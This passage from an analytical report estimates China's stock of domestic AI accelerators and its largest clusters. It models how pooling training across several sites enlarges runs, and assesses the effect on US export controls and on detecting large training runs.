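| Huawei Ascend 950PR | None | 750,000 | 51% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | None | 320,000 | 51% |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 280,000 | 15% |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 160,000 | 13% |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 200,000 | 26% |
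| Hygon | 160,000 | 120,000 | 17% |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | Not estimated | 19% |

Analysts count such different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. ChinaTalk puts the stock through 2025 at 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Its figure for 2026 adds about a million, for a total of roughly 1.9 million. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that have burned out, and its counts for several smaller makers stop in mid-2025.

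Official data support the general size of these estimates. The government's national total of 1.88 million PFLOPS in March 2026 is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, and ChinaTalk's estimates for all chips inside China, including legal and smuggled imports, add up to 1.8 million.

The 910C peaks at about 760 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and the 910B at about 330, though other sources give 370 to 400 for some versions of the 910B. The 950 series reaches 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, half the H100's speed. If the 950's speed is halved at 16 bits, as is usual, it is slower than the 910C for 16-bit training. Huawei gave it smaller dies, probably because large ones are too often defective when made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, but the ranking seems to rely on 4-bit arithmetic, which is mainly useful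 for running finished models.

Cambricon may be growing more slowly than it hoped. It was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but shipped about 100,000 in the first half.

"Domestic" here means designed by Chinese companies, though some parts come from elsewhere. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. The Decoder reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies despite export controls. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

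### Chips that serve users

Half of Huawei's expected 2026 output is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the user's text. Its cheaper memory delivers 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the 910C's. The 950DT, which Huawei also intends for training, delivers 4 terabytes per second, but Huawei scheduled it only for the last quarter of 2026.

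Excluding the 950PR, Ascend production through 2026 comes to about 2 million chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Few 950DTs can be in service yet, and excluding them too leaves about 1.7 million chips, or 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Other makers' chips add perhaps 300,000 H100-equivalents, but they are of many types and mostly slow.

Many of these chips serve users, but ChinaTalk's count doesn't separate them from chips used for training. Chinese models processed 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, which allows a rough estimate of the computing power used to serve them. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the average model uses 30 billion parameters per token and the chips run at 20% of peak speed, this work occupies about 490,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity, including foreign chips.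 The estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, because models can reuse earlier results for repeated text, while writing answers often uses chips less efficiently.

Serving users also pays well. One Ascend card brings in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to DeepSeek operating data cited by Chi and Xu. At that rate, taking 10,000 fully used cards out of service for a 30-day training run would cost about 850 million yuan in revenue. Owners of busy chips have little reason to lend them for less, so pooling is more likely to attract chips that earn little, such as old 910Bs in half-used data centers.

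### The largest clusters

The table lists the largest domestic clusters with published chip counts, along with Huawei's large systems. Its last column is a rough conversion using the speeds above.

| Cluster or system | Accelerators | Status | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan | 50,000, maker not named | Running by June 2026 | 17,000 if 910B, 38,000 if 910C |
| China Mobile | 18,432 NPUs | Running by 2024 | 6,200 if 910B |
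| Z.ai, 1-gigawatt data center | At least 10,000 | Built, partly running in July 2026 | Unknown |
| China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Running in November 2026 | 6,300 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 Ascend 950 | Due in late 2026 | 4,100 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 Ascend 960 | Planned for 2027 | About 16,000 |
| Moore Threads and JD Cloud | 100,000 GPUs | Announced in September 2026 | 15,000 at the speed of older chips |

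Chip counts alone are misleading. China Telecom's 8,192 newer chips are about as fast in total as China Mobile's 18,432, if China Mobile's are 910Bs. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (丁, 张 and colleagues, 2024) describes the China Mobile machine as one cluster and concludes that it can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

Moore Threads and JD Cloud have promised the largest number of chips, 100,000, but haven't given a site or completion date, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Moore Threads says it has connected tens of thousands of its GPUs on a single network. According to ChinaTalk, the company's chips average 15% of an H100's speed. At that speed, all 100,000 would have less computing power than Meituan's 50,000 chips, if those are Ascends. Newer Moore Threads GPUs should do better.

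The Z.ai figures are less certain. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reports that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has finished a data center that will use only domestic chips and has switched on part of it. 中财网's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) puts the number of chips installed at 10,000 or more. Z.ai also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but these may be at other sites.

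Huawei's SuperPoDs are products rather than sites, and a customer could install several in one building. The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Unlike the GPUs in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, its chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighboring chips.

In September 2026, Huawei announced a design for a system of up to a million processors but admitted that it couldn't meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The company can evidently design much larger systems than it can currently fill with chips.

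### Models trained on domestic chips

Shen (2026) noted in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that domestic chips were common for running models in June 2026, but no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them. Several developers have since reported pre-training models on domestic chips, though not always their best models.

| Model | Domestic chips used | Training done on them | One site? |
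|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | 50,000, maker not named | All | Not stated |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's 100-billion-parameter model | Up to 10,112, probably mostly domestic | 33-day run | Nine clusters, locations not stated |
| China Telecom Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910C | All | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training only | Not stated |
| ByteDance Seed-OSS | Number not given | Pre-training | Not stated |

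China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview in early December 2026. The model has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. For three days in late November, the company livestreamed the status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards during training. China Telecom and Huawei made training 15 to 30% faster by adapting the model to the chips, which are relatively slow at operations other than large multiplications. The run probably used a single cluster, since China Telecom has publicized its cross-site trials and would likely have mentioned a second site.

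Meituan, a food delivery and services company, finished training LongCat-2.0 in June, according to Chi and Xu. They describe the 50,000 cards as one cluster, which suggests a single site. They don't say how many cards worked on the same training step or how efficiently the cards ran.

ByteDance has completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and expects the experience to help with larger runs on the next generation, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). Without a chip count, the scale of the training is hard to judge.

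*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that a team including Huawei adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend chips. But this was post-training, which teaches an existing model to follow instructions and takes much less computing than pre-training.

DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026, Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models, even though domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). The runs by Meituan and China Telecom show that the software has improved, but domestic clusters of this size are still new.

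### What stops China from building larger sites?

Electricity doesn't seem to be the main limit yet. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and network equipment, 50,000 need 100 megawatts and 100,000 need 200. Z.ai's 1-gigawatt site could power about 500,000, or a third of Huawei's expected output in 2026. If the site had only slightly more than 10,000 chips in July, they used about 2% of its planned power.

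Power could become a problem at larger sites because Huawei's chips use a lot of it. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment. A site with a million accelerators would need about 2 gigawatts, plus enough cooling. Few companies can arrange that, but no domestic cluster is close to this size.

The western hubs have plenty of land. The data center district in Qingyang alone had more than 110,000 PFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equal to about 145,000 Ascend 910Cs. This capacity is spread over separate data centers and probably includes foreign chips, but it shows that one district can hold far more than 50,000 accelerators.

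Engineers can train with local updates on separate clusters inside one data center, so the networking problems of large clusters are not a reason to build a second site.

Government policy now favors large clusters as well as scattered projects. In September 2026, the industry ministry called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerators, according to Global Times.

Huawei shipped about 3,200 accelerators a day in the first half of 2026, so a 50,000-chip cluster would take about 16 days of shipments and a 100,000-chip cluster about a month. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per 950DT, 100,000 chips would cost $2 billion. A large technology company could afford that, and Huawei or the government could give one buyer priority. That would leave fewer chips for other customers, many of whom need them to serve users.

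Pooling matters mainly for chips already installed at other sites, because new chips can go to one site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has more computing power than all its earlier Ascend chips combined. If production kept growing this fast, old chips would soon be a small share of the total.

But memory may slow that growth. Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the year's 1.5 million Ascends use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and they provide a quarter of the computing power of the year's 910Cs and 950DTs. SMIC has enough capacity to make many more dies, according to SemiAnalysis, but Huawei can't turn them into good training chips without this memory.

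Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects them to supply enough memory for only about one million H100-equivalents of Ascends a year by 2028. Huawei's next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 with 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It has three times the memory of the 950DT version in Epoch AI's estimate and about twice the speed. If memory limits output in 2027, the roughly 1.7 million 910Bs and 910Cs will remain a large share of China's domestic training capacity, and pooling them will be more useful.

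## How much larger a training run does pooling allow?

If a company has a second site as large as its first, pooling could roughly double the largest training run it can do on domestic accelerators. A developer with only medium-sized clusters could gain more, perhaps fourfold from ten sites. But those ten sites together would still do less than half as much training as China's largest well-documented domestic site could alone.

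### The formula

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations that go into the model:

run size = time × sum over sites of (chips × peak speed × utilization) × cross-site efficiency / quality cost

Dividing by the quality penalty removes the operations that only make up for infrequent merging, so the result is the size of the single-site run that would produce an equally good model.

Suppose two sites each have 10,000 Ascend 910Bs, and each chip peaks at 330 trillion operations per second and runs at 30% utilization. Together, the sites perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). If linking them reduces speed by 5% and merging takes 10% more computing, the useful total is 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. One site alone would reach 0.86 × 10²⁵.

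Time and utilization cancel out of that comparison if they are the same at every site, which leaves:

gain over the largest site = cross-site efficiency / (that site's share of total capacity × quality cost)

In the example, the gain is 0.95 / (0.5 × 1.1), or 1.73. Pooling makes the run smaller if the largest site's share exceeds efficiency divided by the quality penalty, which here is 0.95 / 1.1, or 86%.

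Li and colleagues report that the largest cluster in the nine-cluster run, E, had a peak speed of 479 PFLOPS. All nine together had 3,264, or 6.8 times as much. At 94% efficiency, pooling gave a gain of about 6.4 times, before accounting for any loss in model quality. Cluster E failed frequently, though, so it would have been a poor place to train the model alone.

### What each added site costs

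The quality penalty is the least certain term for a run with many sites. From Google's DiLoCo results, Epoch AI estimates a penalty factor of 1.5 for eight sites, or 50%, slightly more than the 36% calculated earlier from the same study. It extrapolates to a factor of about 6 for 10,000 sites. A factor of 1.5 would reduce the gain in the nine-cluster run from 6.4 to about 4.3.

Both of Epoch AI's figures fit a simple rule, in which S is the number of sites:

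quality cost ≈ S^0.195

The rule overstates the extra computing needed for a few sites. It gives a factor of 1.14 for two sites, but Google's 10-billion-parameter model needed no extra computing with two. For dozens or hundreds of sites, the rule extrapolates far beyond any test, and larger models may need less extra computing.

If the rule holds, doubling the number of equal sites multiplies the gain by about 1.75. A new site also has to be above a minimum size to help. Going from ten sites to eleven raises the quality penalty by 1.9%, so the eleventh site has to increase the group's capacity by at least 1.9%, or about a fifth of an average site's capacity. That fraction stays nearly the same for larger groups. Connecting many small data centers to a few big ones can therefore make the result worse.

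### The largest site to beat

Meituan's 50,000 accelerators are the largest domestic cluster known to have trained a model, but at least one site has more chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings can use, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips fill them.

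They conclude that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were running there by November 2026, together equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed this one: Huawei's campus in Wuhu and one in Ulanqab run by the data center company VNET.

Horinger probably serves many customers, and no one has reported a training run that used all of it. It is still the right baseline for estimating how much pooling adds to the largest possible run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December and 141,000 in early 2028.

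### Three cases

All three cases assume a 100-day run at 30% utilization, which is about midway between the 16% of the nine-cluster run and the 38 to 41% that Meta reached on H100s. They also assume that a quarter of the chips keep serving users, in line with the rough estimate for China as a whole. Under these assumptions, Horinger's 910Cs alone could support a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| | Two large sites | Ten mixed sites | National platform |
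|---|---|---|---|
| Combined peak speed, PFLOPS | 160,000 | 48,000 | 1,370,000 |
| Likely method | Synchronous | Local updates | Local updates |
| Link | 3 to 30 Tbit/s | 100 Gbit/s per site | 400 Gbit/s per site |
| Cross-site efficiency | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Quality cost | 1 | 1.57 | 3 |
| Run size, FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| Range, FLOP | 0.5 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 to 12 × 10²⁵ | 1 to 21 × 10²⁶ |
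| Gain over the largest site in the group | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

The ranges set every uncertain input to its worst or best value at once, so the true figure is unlikely to be near either end. Utilization runs from 16% at worst to 40% at best, the share of chips left for users from 75% to 10%, and efficiency from 85% to 98%. The quality penalty runs from 2 to 1.2 for ten sites and from 4 to 2 for the national platform. The ranges don't account for uncertainty about how many chips Horinger has.

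The **two-site case** assumes that one company has two campuses the size of Huawei's in Horinger, both in the same region. A third such campus would raise the run to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same efficiency. No company is known to have two campuses of that size in one region. Huawei's campuses in Horinger and Wuhu are almost 1,200 kilometers apart, and the VNET campus, a little over 100 kilometers from Horinger, has a different operator.

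The link would be large but affordable. A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have about 1.6 trillion parameters. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, far more than the 4.2 million in the earlier examples. At that batch size, the two sites would need about 29 Tbit/s to average their gradients in 5% of the computing time. That is 36 channels of 800 Gbit/s, and Epoch AI assumes a single pair of fibers can carry 64.

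A mixture-of-experts model shifts the choice of method from exchanging gradients between sites toward running a pipeline across them. If the model had 10 trillion parameters and used 600 billion for each token, sending its gradients in the time it takes to compute a step would require 25 Tbit/s. Sending layer outputs through a pipeline would require only about 2.6 Tbit/s, assuming a hidden size of 16,384. Chen and colleagues also found that pipelines between sites suit mixture-of-experts models better.

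Failures may be a bigger problem than the link between sites. If each chip broke down once every five years, a synchronous run on the 157,500 chips in this case would have a failure about every 17 minutes. A single site the size of Horinger would have one every half hour. Local updates would at least keep a failure at one site from stopping the other, and with two sites they might not reduce model quality.

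The mixed case has ten sites with 10,000 chips each. Four sites have 910Cs, four have 910Bs, and two have slower chips that peak at 200 trillion operations per second. Each 910C site holds 16% of the total capacity, so even perfect pooling would give only a 6.3-fold gain. The losses reduce that to 3.8-fold.

This case resembles the nine-cluster run but with ten times as many chips. If the model had one trillion parameters, each exchange would send 2 terabytes in each direction, which takes 160 seconds per direction at 100 Gbit/s. If updating the shared model took another 110 seconds, as in the nine-cluster run, each exchange would take up 6% of a two-hour interval. Updating ten times as many parameters in that time would require about 160 CPU servers instead of 16.

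The ten sites together could support a training run only about a third as large as Horinger could alone. Horinger would hold 63% of the combined capacity of all eleven sites. With a quality penalty of 1.6 for pooling all eleven, the run would be 6% smaller than at Horinger alone. If large models lost less quality and the penalty were only 1.2, the run would be 25% larger.

If all 1.37 million PFLOPS on the national monitoring platform trained the same model for 100 days and nothing was lost, the run would reach 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody could do this, because the platform only monitors the chips. Roughly half of the capacity also probably comes from foreign chips.

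If a quarter of the chips were left for users and the rest were split among 300 equal sites, the run would shrink to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about half that with domestic chips alone. The real sites are far from equal, and many would be too small to take part. A model suited to a run this large would have about 5 trillion parameters, and each site would need 80 terabytes of memory to hold its copy, or 1,250 chips with 64 gigabytes each. More than 70% of China's AI computing centers have at most 300 PFLOPS, or about 900 Ascend 910Bs.

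### Which assumption matters most?

The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the main estimate of 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ten mixed sites.

| Input | From | To | Run size, 10²⁵ FLOP | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site efficiency | 85% | 98% | 5.0 to 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Quality cost | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 to 7.2 | 1.7 |
| Utilization | 16% | 40% | 3.0 to 7.4 | 2.5 |
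| Chips left for users | 75% | 10% | 1.8 to 6.6 | 3.6 |

Cross-site efficiency, the figure that operators advertise, has the least effect on the size of a training run. Raising it from 95% to 98% would make a run 3% larger, while raising utilization from 16% to 30% would almost double its size. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to fall further short of their peak speed than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature. Better software at each site would therefore increase the size of a run more than better links between sites would.

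The share of chips left for users matters most, and it may be higher than a quarter at the sites with the best chips. Shilov (September 2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. With demand that high, idle Ascend chips are probably rare.

This share doesn't affect the gain if it is the same at every site, but it probably varies. A company can clear its own site for an important run more easily than someone else's. If all of Horinger were free and a second site of the same size could spare only a quarter of its chips, pooling would make the run 19% larger instead of 90%.

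### When does bandwidth run out before chips?

With synchronous data parallelism, how much pooling can enlarge a training run depends on the number of accelerators and the batch size, but not on the size of a dense model. The table shows how many Ascend 910Cs two sites can use in total before efficiency falls below 90%, assuming each chip runs at 30% utilization and no transfers overlap with computing.

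| Link | Batch of 10 million tokens | Batch of 63 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 180 | 1,200 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 730 | 4,600 |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 5,800 | 37,000 |
| 32 Tbit/s | 58,000 | 370,000 |

Adding sites lowers these numbers by at most half, but using a mixture-of-experts model lowers them much more. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has about 17 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so a 3.2 Tbit/s link would support only about 2,200 chips instead of 37,000, even with the larger batch.

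Bandwidth is therefore the first constraint on today's networks. The 400 Gbit/s links between the national hubs could not support synchronous training on two clusters of 10,000 accelerators each without pipelining or extensive overlap of communication with computation. The 3.2 Tbit/s in China Telecom's longer trial would be enough for those two clusters if the batch were large. To connect two sites the size of Horinger, an operator would have to equip most of a fiber pair for a single customer.

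With local updates, the bandwidth between sites limits the size of the model, and the number of chips hardly matters. If the sites merge their updates every two hours and can spend at most 10% of that time on it, a 10 Gbit/s line per site supports about 190 billion parameters. A 100 Gbit/s line supports about 1.9 trillion, and a 400 Gbit/s line 7.6 trillion. Streaming the model in pieces or sending fewer bits per number would raise these limits several times over.

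Training a dense model with 1.9 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than two sites the size of Horinger could deliver in 100 days. So a developer that can rent one 100 Gbit/s line for each site, and accepts local updates, will be limited by its supply of chips before it is limited by bandwidth.

A 10 Gbit/s line reverses the order, because a model with 190 billion parameters needs only 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single site with 10,000 Ascend 910Bs could supply in about 50 days. Ordinary cloud connections can be even slower, with Chen and colleagues measuring 1.4 to 5 Gbit/s between cloud regions.

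### Estimates of how far it can scale

Epoch AI has published the most detailed outside estimate, for a hypothetical American training run using 10 gigawatts of power. It assumes data centers next to 23 existing gas power plants, connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber. About 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs training synchronously for 100 days at 30% utilization would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 14 times the upper limit for China's national platform, which the platform could not actually reach.

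The model in this scenario has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion for each token. Epoch AI assumes that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of training text, which allows 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run of 2,000 trillion tokens. At that batch size, the sites take almost 5 seconds to compute each step. They then exchange gradients in 0.22 seconds over 6 Pbit/s links, so distance lengthens the run by less than 5%. Those links have nearly 2,000 times the capacity used in China Telecom's 500-kilometer trial.

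The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. The proportion would be similar for Huawei. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger alone at $6.4 billion, and at its American prices a new 1,200-kilometer cable would cost roughly $70 million. The scenario's weakest assumption is the batch size, which extrapolates to far more text than anyone has used. With a batch a tenth as large, the sites would have half a second per step, and the exchange would take almost half as long as the computing.

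Companies may not split training runs across sites even if it is technically feasible. Epoch AI expects them to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to use several only when they cannot get enough power in one place. Power is not yet the main limit on domestic clusters in China, so Chinese companies largely lack the strongest motive American companies have for linking sites.

Epoch AI thinks gathering enough chips is a harder problem than bandwidth for slower links, too. The largest pre-training runs over the internet that it found in December 2025 had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The Chinese run across nine clusters used more than twice as much compute as the largest of these, with far better connections and a few well-equipped sites instead of many small ones.

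An earlier Epoch AI study estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, partly because companies could spread data centers over several power networks. That estimate depends on future chip production, which China lacks.

### Compared with the largest known runs

| Run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Chinese run across nine clusters | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
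| Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10²⁵, a rough estimate |
| Ten mixed sites, pooled | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Horinger alone | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Two large sites, pooled | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| xAI's Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The figures for Pangu Ultra, GLM-4-Plus and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, which lists Grok 4 as the largest known run in the world. The largest Chinese run of 2026 may be Meituan's. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats as an open question whether Meituan could have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. In 100 days at 30% utilization, a cluster of that size could do 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 910Bs or 10 × 10²⁵ with 910Cs.

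American companies have much more room to grow without pooling. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times the computing capacity of Horinger, according to Cottier and Bye. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly as many as all of China had three months later.

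But not all leading American models are trained in runs that large. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These include some that were the most capable models at the time. The figure includes post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting McCandlish's statement.

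By this measure, Horinger could already train a model with as much computing as most of the 2026 Claude models, without a second site. That would not by itself make the model as good. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss. According to 机器之心's summary, he explains that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that the size of a run is a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than its loss.

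Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating synthetic training text and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. Most of this work can be split into separate jobs, so a company short of computing power may benefit more from using a second site for experiments than from adding it to the main training run.

### Does pooling add much or little?

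Pooling may allow much larger training runs for developers without access to a site like Horinger. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's nine-cluster run, the largest cluster held only 15% of the combined capacity, and pooling made the run four to six times larger than that cluster could have supported alone. Many owners have clusters of about 10,000 chips, and moving installed chips is expensive. Pooling would matter more if memory for new chips were short in 2027.

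The gain can also be large compared with the yearly growth in training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 3.8-fold gain equals ten months of growth, and a 1.9-fold gain equals almost five.

The case that pooling adds little is stronger for the largest runs. Doubling the biggest site's compute takes another site of similar size, and a company that can afford that many chips can usually put them in one place. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DTs. A gigawatt could power about 500,000 of them. Under the same assumptions as the three cases, they could do a run of 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site, 1.6 times as much as two sites the size of Horinger. But Huawei is expected to make fewer 950DTs than that in 2026, so for now the same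 chip shortage limits both DeepSeek's plan and pooling.

A company can also train for longer on one site. One Horinger would match the 100-day run on two sites in 190 days, without a link between sites or any loss of quality. Epoch AI estimates that the longest run that makes economic sense is about nine months, so a 190-day run is viable. But a developer with one site of 10,000 910Cs would need more than a year to match the ten mixed sites, and by then its model would probably be out of date.

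## Does pooling weaken export controls or make large runs harder to detect?

Pooling weakens export controls a little, because it lets a developer use chips that are otherwise too scattered to train a large model. It can't make up for controls that reduce the total number of chips. Splitting a run over several sites also makes it harder to spot from outside, mainly for runs of around 10²⁶ FLOP. Much smaller runs are already hard to spot at one site, and much larger ones need a noticeable share of the accelerators China makes.

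### Which export controls can pooling soften?

Some US controls limit the speed of exported chips, so Chinese developers need more chips for the same run. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s takes about 130,000 Ascend 910Cs or 290,000 910Bs. If that many don't fit at one site, linking sites helps. Pooling can also combine older Nvidia chips, such as the A800s and H800s that different Chinese owners bought before the US restricted them.

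By contrast, a cut in total supply reduces a developer's computing power by the same share whether or not it pools its chips. Suppose ten sites have 10,000 identical chips each. With the efficiency and quality penalty assumed earlier for ten sites, pooling allows a run six times as large as one site could do alone. If a control halves the number of chips at every site, the pooled run also shrinks by half, though the developer is still better off pooling.

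Controls on memory and manufacturing work this way. High-bandwidth memory, which may soon limit Huawei's output, has its own entry on the US control list. In November 2026, the US made it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. The factories must presume such chips are for AI data centers, and now have fewer ways to prove otherwise.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also expect export controls to stay relevant. They point out that training methods that require little communication change how developers can use computing power but don't reduce how much they need.

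A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets exporters apply to sell China chips no faster than roughly Nvidia's H200, but shipments of each product to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. Pooling could combine small lots of H200s bought by different companies. But the exporter must list remote users in China and the buyer must keep out unauthorized ones, so lending the chips to a pool could conflict with the license.

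Pooling also requires idle chips. Chen (2026), in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, reports that China's AI models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. So counting all the scattered chips probably overstates how much pooling can weaken export controls.

### Renting chips in several places abroad

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to data centers that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

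The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 15,840, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

The rule already accounts for pooling. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers" together, meaning networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

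The Chinese run across nine clusters shows why the total matters. The run was not subject to this rule, but its largest cluster would have scored about 7.7 million, so every cluster was under the limit on its own. All nine together would have scored about 52 million, more than four times the limit.

It's less clear how the definition applies to local-update training, where the sites may have different operators and exchange models only every few hours. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027. The limit still allows substantial training. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, almost twice the compute of the nine-cluster run.

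### Do controls cover the links between sites?

The November rule covers AI chips, equipment that contains them, and related software and technology, but not optical transmission equipment. US controls can still restrict sales of that equipment to particular buyers. Huawei, for example, has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so suppliers need a license to sell it anything under US export jurisdiction, including optical parts.

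China makes its own network equipment, including Huawei's and ZTE's systems for connecting distant AI data centers. It is less certain how much of this equipment depends on foreign lasers or signal-processing chips.

Even an effective ban on advanced optical equipment would mainly affect synchronous training, because training with local updates needs only ordinary leased lines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth between machines.

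Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators instead target networking equipment inside servers and the speed of accelerator memory. The networking equipment is a better target because tensor parallelism needs fast connections inside a site, however rarely the sites exchange data. But Huawei also designs its own internal networks, so memory is the more promising control.

### Which signs of a split run remain?

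Many proposals for monitoring AI development assume that a large training run takes place at a large, visible site. The table compares the signs of a run at a few large sites with the signs of a run spread over many small ones.

| Sign | Synchronous, few large sites | Local updates, few large sites | Local updates, many small sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Large | Similar or larger, to offset lost quality | Largest |
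| Power and cooling | Visible at each site | Visible at each site | Similar to ordinary data centers |
| Links | Terabits per second | Ordinary leased lines | Leased lines or the internet |
| Traffic between sites | Heavy in every training step | Bursts minutes or hours apart | Bursts minutes or hours apart |
| Staff and suppliers | Few locations | Few locations | Many locations |

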